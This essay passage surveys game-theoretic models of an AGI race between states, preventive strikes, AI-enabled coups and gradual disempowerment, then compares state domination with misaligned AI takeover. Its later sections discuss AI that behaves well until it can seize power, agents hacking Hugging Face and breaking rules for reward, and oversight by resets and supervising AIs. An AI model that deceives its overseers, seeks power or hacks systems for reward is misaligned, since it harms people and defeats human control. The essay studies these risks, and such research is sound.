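*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a RAND paper, derives both games from a single model. Two countries each choose between a baseline pace and an accelerated one. One gets AGI first, which is worth A, and the other gets a smaller benefit B from adopting it later. If they choose the same pace, each has a 50 per cent chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to x. If either country accelerates, both suffer harm c from misuse, loss of control and conflict between great powers.

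A country that accelerates alone raises its chance of being first from 0.5 to 1 − x, so it gains (0.5 − x)(A − B) and loses c. If the gain is larger than c, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If c is larger, it is also an equilibrium for both countries to hold back. But once one country accelerates, both lose c whether or not the other accelerates, so the other gains by accelerating too.

For example, let A be 100, B be 20 and x be 0.2. The gain from accelerating alone is 0.3 × 80 = 24, so a cost of 10 makes this a prisoner's dilemma and a cost of 30 makes it a trust dilemma. By the same algebra, a country in a trust dilemma should hold back only if the chance that its rival will hold back is greater than the gain divided by the cost. That threshold is 24/30, or 80 per cent, with a cost of 30, and 10 per cent with a cost of 240. The restraint that Katzke and Futerman hope for therefore needs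 a cost far larger than the gain.

Fear of the winner can change the game even if the technology is no more dangerous. Abraham and colleagues assume that coming second still has some value. If a country instead expects the winner to dominate it and rates second place at −100, the gain from accelerating alone rises to 0.3 × 200 = 60. Because this exceeds the cost, which is still 30, the trust dilemma becomes a prisoner's dilemma.

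In a second version of the model, the countries choose again in every round until AGI arrives. This makes restraint easier if its payoff before AGI arrives is higher than that of racing, and if AGI is unlikely to arrive in any given round. In the prisoner's dilemma above, the net gain from accelerating is 24 − 10 = 14. If each country commits to a single pace and AGI has a 10 per cent chance of arriving in each round, restraint is stable when its payoff per round is about 1.6 higher than that of accelerating alone. If the chance is 50 per cent, the payoff has to be 14 higher. Cooperation is therefore harder when AGI seems close, which is when the danger would be most obvious.

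Abraham and colleagues list many things their model leaves out. They assume that both countries have the same payoffs, information and view of the risks, and that the expected harm is the same whether one country accelerates or both do. The last assumption matters a lot, because if a second racer made disaster more likely, a country might do better not to match its rival.

*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), another RAND paper, is gloomier. Mutual cooperation would give its two players, the United States and China, the highest economic growth, but in the basic game, a prisoner's dilemma, they end up sabotaging each other. Root then adds repeated play, the possibility of striking first, and powerful new weapons that an AGI breakthrough might bring. Each addition makes competition and instability worse, whereas Abraham and colleagues find that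 repeated play can make restraint possible. In Root's model, cooperation to prevent the spread of AGI becomes possible only when risks such as misuse and misalignment build up over time.

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, allow one state to be ahead of the other. Each state either pauses, which is completely safe, or races, which carries a 15 per cent chance of catastrophe if it wins. A safe win is worth 1, a safe defeat is worth 1 − W (where W is the size of the winner's advantage) and a catastrophe costs both states C. The result is one of four "worlds":

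- In *Safe Harmony*, catastrophe would be so costly that both states pause.
- In *Preemption*, both states race because each fears the other's victory more than it fears catastrophe.
- In *Trust*, each state will pause if the other does.
- In *Subversion*, the leader pauses and the follower races to catch up.

The paper's formulas give thresholds for C when the states are level, the winner takes everything (W = 1) and a small advantage matters a lot. Both states race if C is below about 1.6, both pause if it is above about 8.9, and they are in the Trust world in between. These thresholds can be converted to Armstrong's measure of enmity. Both states race if each thinks its rival's victory would be more than about 39 per cent as bad as catastrophe, and both pause if each thinks it would be less than about 10 per cent as bad.

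Now suppose that the leader is well ahead and would win 95 per cent of the time if both paused. Pausing is then sensible for the leader whatever the follower does, but the leader shouldn't expect the follower to pause too. Racing against a paused leader would raise the follower's chance of winning from 5 to 19 per cent, and according to the formulas, that is worth the risk unless C is above about 3.9.

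Roussel and colleagues also find that uncertainty makes a pause more likely. If a small advantage matters half as much as before, the two thresholds for states that are level fall from 1.6 and 8.9 to about 0.8 and 2.2. The researchers describe this as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible. But in their formulas one state always wins, so the change only reduces how much a lead or a sprint affects which state wins. A government that doubted superintelligence was possible might see no reason to pause.

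The paper argues that states are moving towards a pause because experts, the public and governments have grown more worried about losing control of AI. Its evidence includes open letters, opinion polls and the AI safety institutes that governments began to create in 2023. This is reasonable evidence of growing concern, but it doesn't show how states would weigh that concern against losing to a rival, which the model depends on. A government can fund a safety institute while still fearing its rival more.

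### Why a rival might strike first

In most of these models, a state that is falling behind can only race harder or give up, but a real state could also attack. Katzke and Futerman explain why this might be rational if superintelligence would bring a decisive advantage. A system that could prevent nuclear retaliation would put a rival at its owner's mercy, so the rival would have a strong reason to destroy the data centres or chip factories before the system was finished. This would be a preventive attack, meaning one intended to stop a rival before it becomes too strong to resist.

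Attacking a nuclear power is dangerous too, but Katzke and Futerman note that the attacker could use cyberattacks or conventional weapons and hope to keep the war limited. The victim would also want to avoid a nuclear war, so it might not retaliate with full force. The option of a non-nuclear attack could therefore make war more likely, because it looks less suicidal.

Suppose, as an invented example, that a government sees a 40 per cent chance that its rival's project will lead to its own subjugation, which it considers as bad as nuclear war. If it attacks, there is a 15 per cent chance of nuclear war. If nuclear war does not follow, the attack has a 50 per cent chance of ending the project, and if it fails, the original danger remains. The total chance of nuclear war or subjugation after an attack is 0.15 + 0.85 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.32, which is less than 0.40, so the government attacks. If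 it thought subjugation only half as bad as nuclear war, the expected harm would be 0.235 from attacking and 0.20 from waiting, counting nuclear war as 1, so it would wait. Even with the same probabilities, its decision depends on what it expects the rival to do after winning.

Katzke and Futerman think that a state could race to superintelligence without a serious risk of war only under one of three conditions:

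1. **Its rivals don't understand what superintelligence would mean.** But then they aren't racing, and the state has lost its main reason to race.
2. **It can hide how close it is.** They think this is unlikely, since rivals can watch its energy use, construction, supply chains and researchers.
3. **Its rivals think they have a good enough chance of winning to make an attack not worth the risk.** But that means a very close race, with no lead to spend on safety.

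If rivals can steal a country's AI research, racing brings it no lasting lead, and if they can't, they have more reason to attack. Katzke and Futerman add that the tight security needed to keep spies out would probably concentrate the work in fewer places, making it easier to destroy.

This argument assumes that superintelligence could defeat nuclear deterrence, which Fearon doubts. If he is right, a rival that shared his view would have much less reason to attack. But Rendall and colleagues point out that even an unjustified fear of a first strike could make states quick to attack in a crisis. Because AI is hard to count and test, two states could look at the same systems and each conclude that it would win a war. An undetected cyberattack might also leave one of them weaker than it thought when it entered a confrontation.

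A race could also leave states less time to reconsider their decisions. Rendall and colleagues worry that it would speed up the automation of warfare, and that some states might let AI take part in decisions to launch nuclear weapons. Several countries have given assurances that they won't, but the Soviet Union built a partly automatic launch system known as the "dead hand", and a weaker state that was falling behind might want something similar.

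In "Racing Toward Clarity", her chapter in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Sarah Kreps argues that accelerating AGI development could make relations between the great powers more stable. This might work if much of the danger comes from states' uncertainty about what AGI will do, since that uncertainty would end sooner. But a state that expected AGI to lead to its defeat would still want to act before AGI arrived. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, prefers mutual restraint and resilience to threats of preventive war.

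### Where the fear comes from

Each of these models requires the modeller to choose a value for what a state loses if its rival wins. Armstrong and colleagues use enmity, Abraham and colleagues use the difference between first and second place, and Roussel and colleagues use the winner's advantage. None of the models describes what the winning state wants or what it would do to anyone.

Game-theoretic models of the race can't show that a rival's aims are harmful. Two governments close to AGI might be equally afraid of each other, even though one plans to plunder its neighbours and the other only wants them to leave it alone. If the two are otherwise alike, an observer would enter the same enmity into the model for both and get the same race, with the same chance of disaster. The fact that states race in these models is therefore no evidence that their aims are harmful. The models do show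 how dangerous it is for states to believe that their rivals' aims are harmful, whether or not they are right.

Mistaken fear of a rival could do great harm. In Armstrong's two-team race with a gap of 0.3, raising enmity from 0.5 to 1 increases the chance of disaster from 40 to 70 per cent. If the rival would have used its victory mildly, both teams have run that extra risk needlessly. If the fear is justified, some extra risk might be worth taking, at least for the state that would otherwise be conquered. Other countries would face the same disaster without having any say, and none of these models includes a payoff for them.

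The models also treat each country as one player. Roussel and colleagues mention the American president's four-year election cycle, which may reward choices that are bad for the country in the long run. A leader who hoped to use AGI to escape elections might value winning far more than his citizens would. A model that used his payoffs would correctly describe his incentives, but not the country's.

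## How a race could narrow the aims that AGI serves

Game-theoretic models treat each state's aims as fixed and predict how fast it will race. The race might also change those aims. A government that wanted AGI only for defence could end up using it to control other countries or its own citizens. This could happen in at least five ways.

Suppose a democracy called Norland is six months ahead of a hostile, nuclear-armed rival in the race to AGI. Its leaders want AGI first because they fear what the rival would do with it, and they have no wish to conquer anyone.

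### Why rivals put relative gains first

A country in a dangerous rivalry cares about its strength relative to its rival, as well as how well its own people live. Suppose that Norland is short of chips and can start only one of two projects. New medicines would be worth 10 to Norland and 8 to the rival, which would soon copy them. A tool for disabling enemy networks would be worth 3 to Norland and −4 to the rival. If Norland scores each project by subtracting w times the rival's gain from its own, the medicines score 10 − 8w and the tool scores 3 + 4w. The tool scores higher once w is above 7/12, or about 0.58. Norland could therefore choose the tool without hating its rival, as long as it considers a gain for the rival a bit more than half as bad as an equal gain for itself is good.

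*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes a related pressure on governments. A state that relied on people for defence, economic development or regulation could lose ground to one that handed more of this work to AI. Each government therefore has a reason to automate early, whatever its citizens would prefer.

However, the uses of AI that make a country strong are often the same ones that make its people better off. If Fearon is right that the greatest military benefit may come from a more efficient defence industry, even a government that cared only about power would want AGI to improve a lot of ordinary production. Helping a rival can also make a country safer. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) suggests that American diplomats could emphasise work on eradicating diseases, because a rival that expects to benefit from American AI has less reason to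 fear it.

The pressure to use AGI harmfully is probably strongest in the first months, when chips are scarce and the government thinks its lead may not last long. Norland's legislature could still move the money back to medicine if someone tells it what the government is spending.

### Secrecy and haste

A race gives a government a reason to decide quickly and a reason to share its plans with as few people as possible, since a rival could copy or attack any plans it learned about. Katzke and Futerman conclude that a racing state would develop superintelligence fast, in secret and without public input. They argue that even if the finished system were compatible with democracy, the process that produced it would not have been accountable to anyone.

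Several gaps in American law could let the government keep an AI programme secret from most of Congress. The Pentagon runs its most sensitive weapons work as special access programmes. Patell and Guest explain that the Secretary of Defense can waive part of the normal reporting on such a programme and inform only a few senior members and staff of the relevant congressional committees. The president must normally notify the intelligence committees before a covert action. In "extraordinary circumstances" the president can instead tell a group of eight congressional leaders, or give no advance notice and explain afterwards "in a timely fashion". Congress and the White House have disagreed about what that phrase means. Patell and Guest warn that these exceptions could keep Congress uninformed indefinitely.

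The rules on open military force are not much tighter. In 2011 the US government argued that its air strikes in Libya did not amount to "hostilities", and that the 60-day limit on operations without congressional approval therefore did not apply. A 2014 war powers bill that never became law defined a significant armed conflict as a combat operation that involved members of the armed forces and lasted, or was likely to last, more than a week. Patell and Guest point out that a first strike with AI-derived weapons might involve no human soldiers and take much less than a week.

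Some secrecy is justified. *The AI stack’s architecture is a constitution. It’s being written without us* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2026) argues for openness but accepts that nobody should give an unverified stranger an AI that can help make a pathogen. Leicht, in *Locked Down*, worries that security policy could put advanced AI under the control of the intelligence agencies or capricious political appointees. But he thinks governments can design that policy to spread power by dividing control between intelligence and civilian agencies, between the executive and the legislature, and between government and outside bodies.

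Haste is harder to deal with than secrecy, because a government can give more legislators security clearances but can't easily give them more time. In the ECPS interview *Superintelligent AI Could Be Used to Undermine Democracy or Entrench Authoritarian Power*, the researcher Tom Davidson warns that democratic institutions may struggle to govern innovation at machine speed. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, makes a similar point and adds that some solutions, such as agreements to share power after AGI, are feasible only if people work on them beforehand.

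Suppose that Norland's government plans to sabotage its rival's chip factories and has to brief eight legislators. If they hear about it a month before, they can threaten to withhold money or tell the rest of the legislature. By the day after, the sabotage has already happened and the rival may be planning its reply.

### Keeping everyone else from building AGI

Reaching AGI first would not end Norland's fear, because its rival would be only six months behind. Norland could try to make its lead permanent, and some Americans have hoped for something like this. Katzke and Futerman quote Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, who wrote in 2024 that a coalition of democracies might use AI to gain lasting military superiority, leading to an "eternal 1991", a reference to the year the Soviet Union collapsed and left the United States without an equal.

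To stop its rival from building AGI, Norland would first have to know what the rival was building. Patell and Guest describe a similar difficulty for the United States. To reassure other countries, it would have to show that it had no dangerous AI systems they didn't know about, and this could require invasive tracking of computing power to rule out secret data centres. Norland would face the same problem without its rival's help if the rival didn't want to cooperate.

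Norland would also have to keep watching other countries, since one that gave up its AGI project today could start another next year. If developers learned to build AGI with fewer chips, Norland would have to look for smaller facilities in more countries, including countries that had never threatened it. If it couldn't persuade the owners of a facility to close it, it would have to punish them, or sabotage or bomb the facility. Norland would then be spying on and coercing other countries with no obvious end date, and its leaders could still sincerely describe every part of this as self-defence.

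Norland might, however, stay ahead without stopping anyone. Patell and Guest mention the possibility that the United States would "outgrow and out-innovate its adversaries", and in some of Sytsma's simulations an early economic lead keeps growing by itself. Better defences could also make a rival's AGI less frightening. Patell and Guest discuss "active shields", weapons that can fire only in response to an attack. If these worked, Norland could protect itself and even share the design, because nobody could use it to strike first. Patell and Guest consider the idea speculative, partly because someone has to translate "in response to an attack" into signals that a machine can recognise.

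Not all inspection is domination. An agreement in which every country gave up superintelligence would also need inspectors, who might look at the same data centres. But they would visit Norland too, and other countries would have had a say in the rules.

Norland's allies could stop it at this point. It may need their territory for its sensors, their companies for parts, and their votes to make sanctions work. Allies who thought the sabotage would start a war could refuse all three. They would be less likely to refuse if they depended on Norland's AI for their own defence. Norland would also find it harder to coerce a nuclear-armed rival than a weaker country, if Fearon is right that such a rival could keep its ability to retaliate.

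### When rulers need their people less

Even a dictator needs people to pay taxes, run the ministries and carry guns. Kulveit and colleagues argue that governments serve their populations partly because they depend on them in this way, and that this dependence may matter even more than elections. They draw on Charles Tilly's argument that states became more inclusive and responsive as they came to rely on citizens for labour, taxes and military service. AI could remove that reliance bit by bit, without a coup or anyone deciding to take power away from the public. Kulveit and colleagues call this gradual disempowerment.

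The public could lose bargaining power if the government came to depend less on taxing people's work. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a government gets 60 per cent of its revenue from these taxes, and that a general strike stops half of that work. The government loses 30 per cent of its revenue for as long as the strike lasts. If AI does most of the work, so that only 5 per cent of revenue comes from people's labour, the same strike costs the government 2.5 per cent. Kulveit and colleagues point to a real parallel in rentier states, whose revenue comes largely from oil or similar sources. Their governments need less from their citizens and can use the money to buy the loyalty of the army and the rich.

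Soldiers and police officers restrain a government because they can refuse its orders, and because it has to avoid treating their communities too badly. Fisher, in *Liberty by Design*, writes that most soldiers would refuse an order to fire on civilians. He adds that office staff may refuse to do something unethical, or may tell the public about it. A fully automated army or ministry would have nobody in it to refuse orders or inform the public. AI could also help a government predict protests and break them up early. If AI drafted and interpreted the law, citizens might find the law too complicated to use against the state.

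Kulveit and colleagues list competition between states as one reason why governments would automate. AI could also cut the cost of administration, and an AI official would not build up a power base or object to a policy on grounds of conscience. Gradual disempowerment could therefore happen without a race, though a race could speed it up. Elections would continue but have less and less effect on what governments do. For a while, the change might even look like good government, with less crime, less petty corruption and better public services.

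Kulveit and colleagues argue that the obvious remedy, taxing the companies that own the AI and sharing the money out, makes people more dependent on the state just as the state comes to depend less on them. A citizen who lives on a government payment has more to lose by opposing the government than one who lives on wages.

This reply is weaker in countries where voters can still remove the government. A majority there can use its votes to protect the payments it receives, as pensioners do in many democracies even though most of them no longer work. Norway was an established democracy when it found oil and has remained one, which suggests that such income does less harm where strong institutions already exist. Nobody has measured how much of a government's good behaviour comes from elections and how much from its need for workers and soldiers, so it is hard to say how much would survive without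 that need.

Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025), in *AGI, governments, and free societies*, describe two dangers of AGI. The state could use AGI for surveillance and control and become despotic, or private groups with AGI could become so capable that the state lost its legitimacy. In the second case, the state might be too weak to pursue narrow aims at home or abroad.

As an extreme case, Kulveit and colleagues imagine a state that works only to preserve itself and treats people as an inconvenience. This aim would be narrow, but perhaps no ruler would have chosen it, and in that respect the outcome would be closer to loss of control than to misuse.

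Suppose crowds in Norland protest against the sabotage campaign. Before AGI, dockers could have refused to load the weapons and reservists could have stayed at home. Once the ports and drones are automated, the protesters have to persuade other voters instead, and the next election may be three years away.

### The few who give the orders

A government that no longer needs the public may still include many people who disagree with each other, such as ministers, generals, judges and party officials. If the AI takes instructions from only a few of them, those few may no longer need the rest.

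Katzke and Futerman support their warning about this by citing Daniel Deudney and Devanshu Singh's essay *Bounding Power ~ ∞* (2024). Deudney's earlier book, *Bounding Power*, is about republican theories of security, a tradition in which people stay free by limiting any power that could become despotic. Katzke and Futerman argue that superintelligence would be so powerful that effective limits on it seem implausible. If so, the best available outcome might be "enlightened despotism", in which the ruler happens to be good but nobody could restrain him if he weren't.

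*AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), a report for Forethought, examines how a small group might use AI to take power. People who plan a coup have always needed many helpers, any of whom could refuse or reveal the plan. Advanced AI could do much of the helpers' work. The danger is greatest if the AI is loyal to a few individuals, or if only a few people have access to the most capable systems.

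People who build AI have worried about this for years. In 2017, OpenAI founders Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever urged their co-founder Elon Musk to avoid a structure that would let him "become a dictator if you chose to", according to an essay by Andy Hall republished on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy (2026). AI companies now write documents describing how their models should behave. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, points out that these documents influence how the companies train their models, so they are a means of control as well as a statement of values. In a national project, anyone who could quietly edit such a document could change whom the system obeyed.

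Constitutions were invented to restrain rulers who might abuse their power, and the same methods might work on people who control an AI. In *The Enlightened Absolutists*, Hall says that constitutions discourage abuses of power, partly by dividing it. He cites the Greek historian Polybius, who thought the Roman Republic was stable because the consuls, the senate and the popular assemblies could check each other. A government could require several agencies to approve any change to its AI's instructions. It could also leave several companies with systems of similar strength, so that anyone planning a coup with one system would have to face the others.

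Katzke and Futerman's argument is therefore strongest where one project is far ahead of every other. A race could create such a lead by encouraging a government to merge its companies' projects into one. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article argues that this would be a mistake even in competitive terms, because an authoritarian state is already good at centralising and faces no domestic consequences for it. On this view, a democracy does better to rely on its variety, which an authoritarian state can't copy without losing control. That may be right in the long run, but it might not reassure a frightened president whose country has a six-month lead.

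Leaders can also use precautions against a coup to prepare one. A commenter on *AI-enabled coups* at the internet forum LessWrong suggested that leaders might respond to the danger by putting their own allies in charge of AI laboratories, and might even race harder against China. They could do this while sincerely believing they were protecting the country from someone worse.

In Norland, a court might rule that the government can't use its AI to track the people who organised the protests. The court has no police force, so it relies on officials to obey. If the system's instructions put the courts above the president, and nobody has secretly changed those instructions, the system stops tracking the organisers. Otherwise, the ruling takes effect only if the few people who give the system its orders choose to follow it.

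### Why a winner might be generous

A winner might have little reason to do any of this. If AGI made Norland safe and rich, Norland would have less to fear from other countries and could help them at very little cost. If its economy grew a hundredfold, 1 per cent of its annual income would equal its whole annual income before AGI. Even leaders who cared only slightly about foreigners might be willing to give that much away each year. Patell and Guest add that a country that ruled the world as a tyrant would lose its reputation, and that it might have done better by growing faster than everyone else.

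A selfish ruler can also have reasons to be mild. *Some Economics of Artificial Super Intelligence* makes this argument about an acquisitive superintelligence that has humanity trapped, but the reasoning comes from the economics of human rulers. Suppose people produce 100 a year. A ruler who takes everything gets 100 once, and then the people starve or stop working. A ruler who takes 40 a year has 120 after three years and can carry on. Someone who expects to rule for a long time therefore has an interest in keeping people productive, but only while their output matters to the ruler. If AGI does all the work, the ruler loses nothing by neglecting them, which is the situation Kulveit and colleagues fear. The argument from plenty is better in that case, since it requires only a little goodwill.

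States have also held back before. Patell and Guest note that at some points in the Cold War, the United States designed its nuclear forces to keep relations with the Soviet Union stable, even though this made it less able to win a nuclear war.

A country would find it much harder to prove in advance that it will be generous. Patell and Guest consider what the United States could do to convince its rivals, and the main difficulty is that an aggressive country would make the same promises as a restrained one. Spending heavily on reassurance wouldn't distinguish them, because the aggressive country would have even more reason to pay. It wants to avoid a preventive attack now and to dominate everyone later. Once it has won, the money is gone whatever it does, so having spent it gives the country no reason to keep its word.

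A promise is more credible if the winner would lose more than it gained by breaking it. Patell and Guest suggest, for example, that the United States could keep many of its AI chips in a foreign country and use them remotely. The host could seize or destroy the chips if the United States attacked a rival. But a winner wealthy enough to be generous with little sacrifice could also bear such penalties easily, and a country with overwhelming military power might take the chips back. Patell and Guest do not think rivals would need complete reassurance, however. A rival that doubts whether the United States could dominate it, or would want to, might need only a little more reassurance to decide against an attack.

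Intentions can also change. Patell and Guest point out that different people may be in office by the time a country has AGI, and that the same people may want different things once they have that much power. This weakens the case that a democracy would be a generous winner. Citizens can vote out a leader who abuses AGI, as long as elections still work, but elections also mean that Norland's present leaders can't promise how the next ones will use it.

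## Whether a state's aims could do as much harm as misaligned AI

A state that won the race and then broke all its promises could do terrible harm and still do less than an AI that nobody controlled. Whether the two are comparable depends partly on what "as harmful" means. It can mean how bad each outcome would be if it happened, or how much each should worry us beforehand, which also depends on how likely it is. Someone can consistently judge the two comparable in one sense but not the other.

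### How bad and how likely

Let a good future be worth 1 and a future with nobody in it be worth 0. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that a misaligned AI takes over, and that this would leave a tenth of the value of a good future. The expected loss is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. Suppose there is also a 20 per cent chance that one state comes to dominate the world, and that this would leave half the value. The expected loss is 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10. On these numbers, state domination has a slightly larger expected loss, although if it happened it would be only a bit more than half as bad as an AI takeover.

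All four numbers are invented, and small changes to them reverse the result. The two risks would be equal if domination were 18 per cent likely. If domination left 0.7 of the value, it would have to be 30 per cent likely to equal the risk from misaligned AI.

The scale also continues below 0, because a regime that kept people alive to torment them would be worse than an empty world. If domination usually leaves a world worth 0.6, but some winners are so cruel that they leave one worth −1, about 31 per cent of winners would have to be that cruel for the average to fall to 0.1, the value assumed for an AI takeover. So anyone who thinks domination is as bad on average as an AI takeover has to believe that such cruelty is fairly common among winners, that ordinary domination is much worse than 0.6, or that an AI takeover would be milder than the example assumes.

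Nobody knows the real probabilities. Rendall and colleagues quote a 2023 review by Rose Hadshar, who found it hard to be extremely confident either that power-seeking by misaligned AI is a large threat to humanity's survival or that it is no threat at all. They also cite investigations of a 2026 incident, in which OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face, as evidence that AI systems knowingly break rules in pursuit of reward. The incident makes it harder to put the chance of an AI takeover at zero, but it is weak evidence about how large that chance is.

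### The case that a human ruler could be worse

The example assumes that a human ruler would leave more of value than an AI would. Davidson (2025), in *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, leans towards the opposite view. He presents this as a rough research note, and he is writing about one person or a small group who use AI to take over the world. His argument goes roughly like this:

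1. People fall far short of their own moral standards, while today's AI systems are more patient, honest and selfless than people are.
2. Training explains the difference. Evolution often rewarded selfishness and cruelty, and people still profit from them. AI developers can choose what to reward, and they can watch an AI's actions, and even its reasoning, much more closely than society can watch a person's.
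3. Future AI will therefore probably live up to human moral standards better than a randomly chosen person would.
4. But an AI that has seized power is not a typical AI, because the takeover is evidence that its training failed.
5. A person who has seized power is not typical either, and is probably much worse than average.
6. The AI would also be more competent, and so less likely to make a disastrous mistake, although a human ruler who took an AI's advice could do equally well.

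The fourth and fifth premises matter most because they can reverse the third. Suppose eight out of ten possible AIs would leave 0.9 of the value and the other two would leave nothing. Suppose also that half of the people who might rule would leave 0.7 and the other half 0.5. The average AI then leaves 0.72 and the average person 0.60. But if only the bad AIs and the worse half of people ever seize power, an AI takeover leaves nothing and a human one leaves 0.5.

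In between, the result depends on how much more likely AIs and people with worse values are to seize power than those with better values. If they are twice as likely, an AI takeover leaves 0.60 on average and a human takeover leaves 0.57. If they are four times as likely, an AI takeover leaves 0.45 and a human takeover leaves 0.54, so a human ruler is better.

Davidson thinks that the connection between seizing power and having bad goals is fairly loose for AI. He argues that whether an AI seizes power depends mostly on whether it accepts correction and respects the law, and only partly on its long-term goals. Developers could fail to make it cooperative and still give it decent goals. He thinks the connection may be very strong for people. Those willing to seize the world are more likely to have "dark triad" traits (narcissism, Machiavellianism and psychopathy), and people can be cruel out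 of revenge or sadism, which he thinks is less likely in an AI. However, he notes that a dictator might behave better once his power was secure, because someone who already had everything would gain less by mistreating others.

Davidson also has a serious doubt about extrapolating from today's models. Developers may train future systems mostly on tasks that software can grade, such as programming or AI research, and relatively little on kindness. An AI trained this way might come to care about keeping projects on schedule, or about avoiding anything a task doesn't strictly require. If it took over, it might do very little that people would value.

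Extending the argument to states weakens the fifth premise. A person who plots to rule the world reveals a lot about his character by trying. But a government might win a race because it feared its rival, so its victory is weaker evidence that its leaders are unusually bad. The premise regains some of its force if those leaders rose through a system that rewards ruthlessness, or if a small group takes over the state after it wins. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion of *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover* was not confident that even the US government controlling the world would be good.

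### What a takeover would reveal about AI

Several commenters objected that Davidson relies too much on how AI behaves now. Good behaviour in training is weak evidence of an AI's goals, and a capable AI might behave well only until it had a chance to take over. One commenter compared the model Claude to an alien that has landed on Earth and realised that people will kill it unless it is nice. Another asked whether there was any evidence that Claude would become less nice if someone convinced it that it ruled the world. Even if tests showed that Claude stayed nice, they would be limited evidence about a far more capable system.

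They also disagreed about whether an AI's goals would be alien. Davidson expects AI to care about things that people can understand, because he thinks humans and machines learn many of the same concepts. A critic replied that neural networks often learn goals their trainers never intended. But an unintended goal can still be easy to understand. In an example from the discussion, a system meant to identify tumours learned to identify measuring rulers instead. People would understand the goal of an AI devoted to rulers, but that would not reassure them. Rendall and colleagues mention a more hopeful possibility, that a superintelligence would arrive at the values people would hold if they were impartial and ideally rational. Philosophers dispute this, and an AI might know what was right without doing it.

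I think the dispute comes down to how hard alignment is, which affects both how likely a takeover is and how bad it would be. Suppose alignment is equally likely to be easy or hard. If it is easy, a takeover has a 2 per cent chance and leaves 0.6 of the value. If it is hard, a takeover has a 30 per cent chance and leaves nothing. Weighting the two cases equally gives an average value of 0.3. But 15 of every 16 takeovers happen where alignment is hard, so the average value after a takeover is only about 0.04. This is a strong reason to doubt Davidson's conclusion, because someone who thinks AI would probably have good values should still expect most of the danger to come from the cases where it doesn't.

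One reply is that people deciding whether to work on alignment should care more about cases where developers would otherwise only just fail, because that is where their work could make the difference. In those cases, the AI might keep some human values. That may be a good reason for these people to use a higher figure than 0.04, but it doesn't change how bad the typical takeover would be.

### Comparing the two futures

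The table compares a typical misaligned AI that has taken over with a state that dominates the world and pursues narrow aims.

| | Misaligned AI | Dominant state |
|---|---|---|
| **Survival** | Everyone may die, even if the AI has no hostility towards people | Most people probably survive, though a genocidal regime could kill a large share |
| **Freedom** | Nobody has any that the AI does not allow | The rulers keep theirs, and others may keep some |
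| **Reversibility** | None after extinction, and probably little otherwise | Possible while the regime still has rivals or depends on people |
| **Treatment of outsiders** | Everyone is an outsider | Foreigners and opponents at home are most at risk |
| **Long-run future** | Depends on goals that nobody chose | Depends on the rulers' goals, which probably include some things that people value |

The clearest difference is in whether humanity would survive. Almost no competent person wants humanity to die out, as a critic of Davidson pointed out, whereas many goals an AI might have would lead it to kill everyone as a side effect. Another commenter replied that no conqueror has been able to do without other people, and that Hitler might have killed more than 95 per cent of humanity if he could have replaced anyone on Earth with machines he preferred. The critic answered that, beyond physical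 comfort, people mostly want something from other people, such as love or fear. The other side expected AI companions to meet those needs just as well.

The critic's point gives a ruler a reason to keep people alive, but not to treat them well. A dictator who enjoys being feared needs people alive to fear him. People may therefore be much more likely to survive domination by a ruler than an AI takeover, though in some cases the survivors may be worse off. Causing suffering doesn't help achieve most goals, so an indifferent AI would have little reason to do it deliberately, whereas people have done it for revenge, religion and their ideas of justice. If some futures are worse than extinction, a cruel human ruler may be more likely to cause them than an AI that wanted something unrelated to us.

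Averages can also hide how a state treats outsiders. If the winner has 5 per cent of the world's people, gives them a future worth 1 and leaves everyone else with 0.3, the average is about 0.34. The winner's citizens might think the race had gone very well. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, call the group whose goals an AI serves its "alignment target". An AI gives no weight to the aims of anyone outside its target, so it may frustrate them without limit. For a state's AI, the target might be the nation, the government or one person.

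Long-run outcomes are the hardest to compare. In the LessWrong discussion, one person suggested that even a terrible dictator would care little about distant galaxies, so people there might live well. Another replied that a ruler who wanted to live as long as possible would have a use for all the energy and matter he could reach. Neither had evidence for their view, and both assumed that the dictator or his goals would last.

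### How a regime could outlive its founders

In Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that AGI would make it possible to build an institution that pursued almost any chosen goal for millions, and perhaps trillions, of years. They focus on feasibility and say much less about whether anyone will build one.

Regimes have usually ended because foreigners invaded, leaders died, new technology changed people's values, or supporters rebelled. Foreign invasion ended Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" after 12 years. The economist Bryan Caplan argues that the succession of leaders was by far the biggest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China. But Finnveden and colleagues report an analysis by Anders Sandberg suggesting that the average dictator would rule for only four more years if nobody aged. Longer lives would therefore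 do little to preserve a regime unless it also dealt with the other threats.

To do as much harm as misaligned AI, a state would first have to preserve its goals. Founders have traditionally left laws and books, and their successors argue about how to apply them to situations the founders never imagined. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that founders could instead leave an AI, after spending a long time telling it what they would want in difficult cases. They might also leave a digital copy of a human brain. When a new dilemma arose, the regime could start a fresh copy, explain the situation and follow its judgement.

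Digital storage makes these copies very durable. If each copy of a stored digit has a 1 per cent chance of becoming corrupted, and the errors are independent, the majority of three copies will be wrong about once in 3,400 cases. With five copies, it will be wrong about once in 100,000. A meteor that hit one computer would damage everything on it, so the regime would also keep copies in many places.

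The regime would then need AI soldiers, officials and engineers that stayed loyal. This is harder, because an AI might change its goals as it learns about the world. The regime could regularly reset each system to a version it had already tested, and use other systems to supervise it. For important decisions, it could question several fresh copies separately and compare their answers. If certain ideas kept changing the AIs' minds, it could ban research into them, or halt technological progress altogether. Finnveden and colleagues are more confident about storing goals than about keeping AIs loyal, because they can't rule out every way an AI's values might drift.

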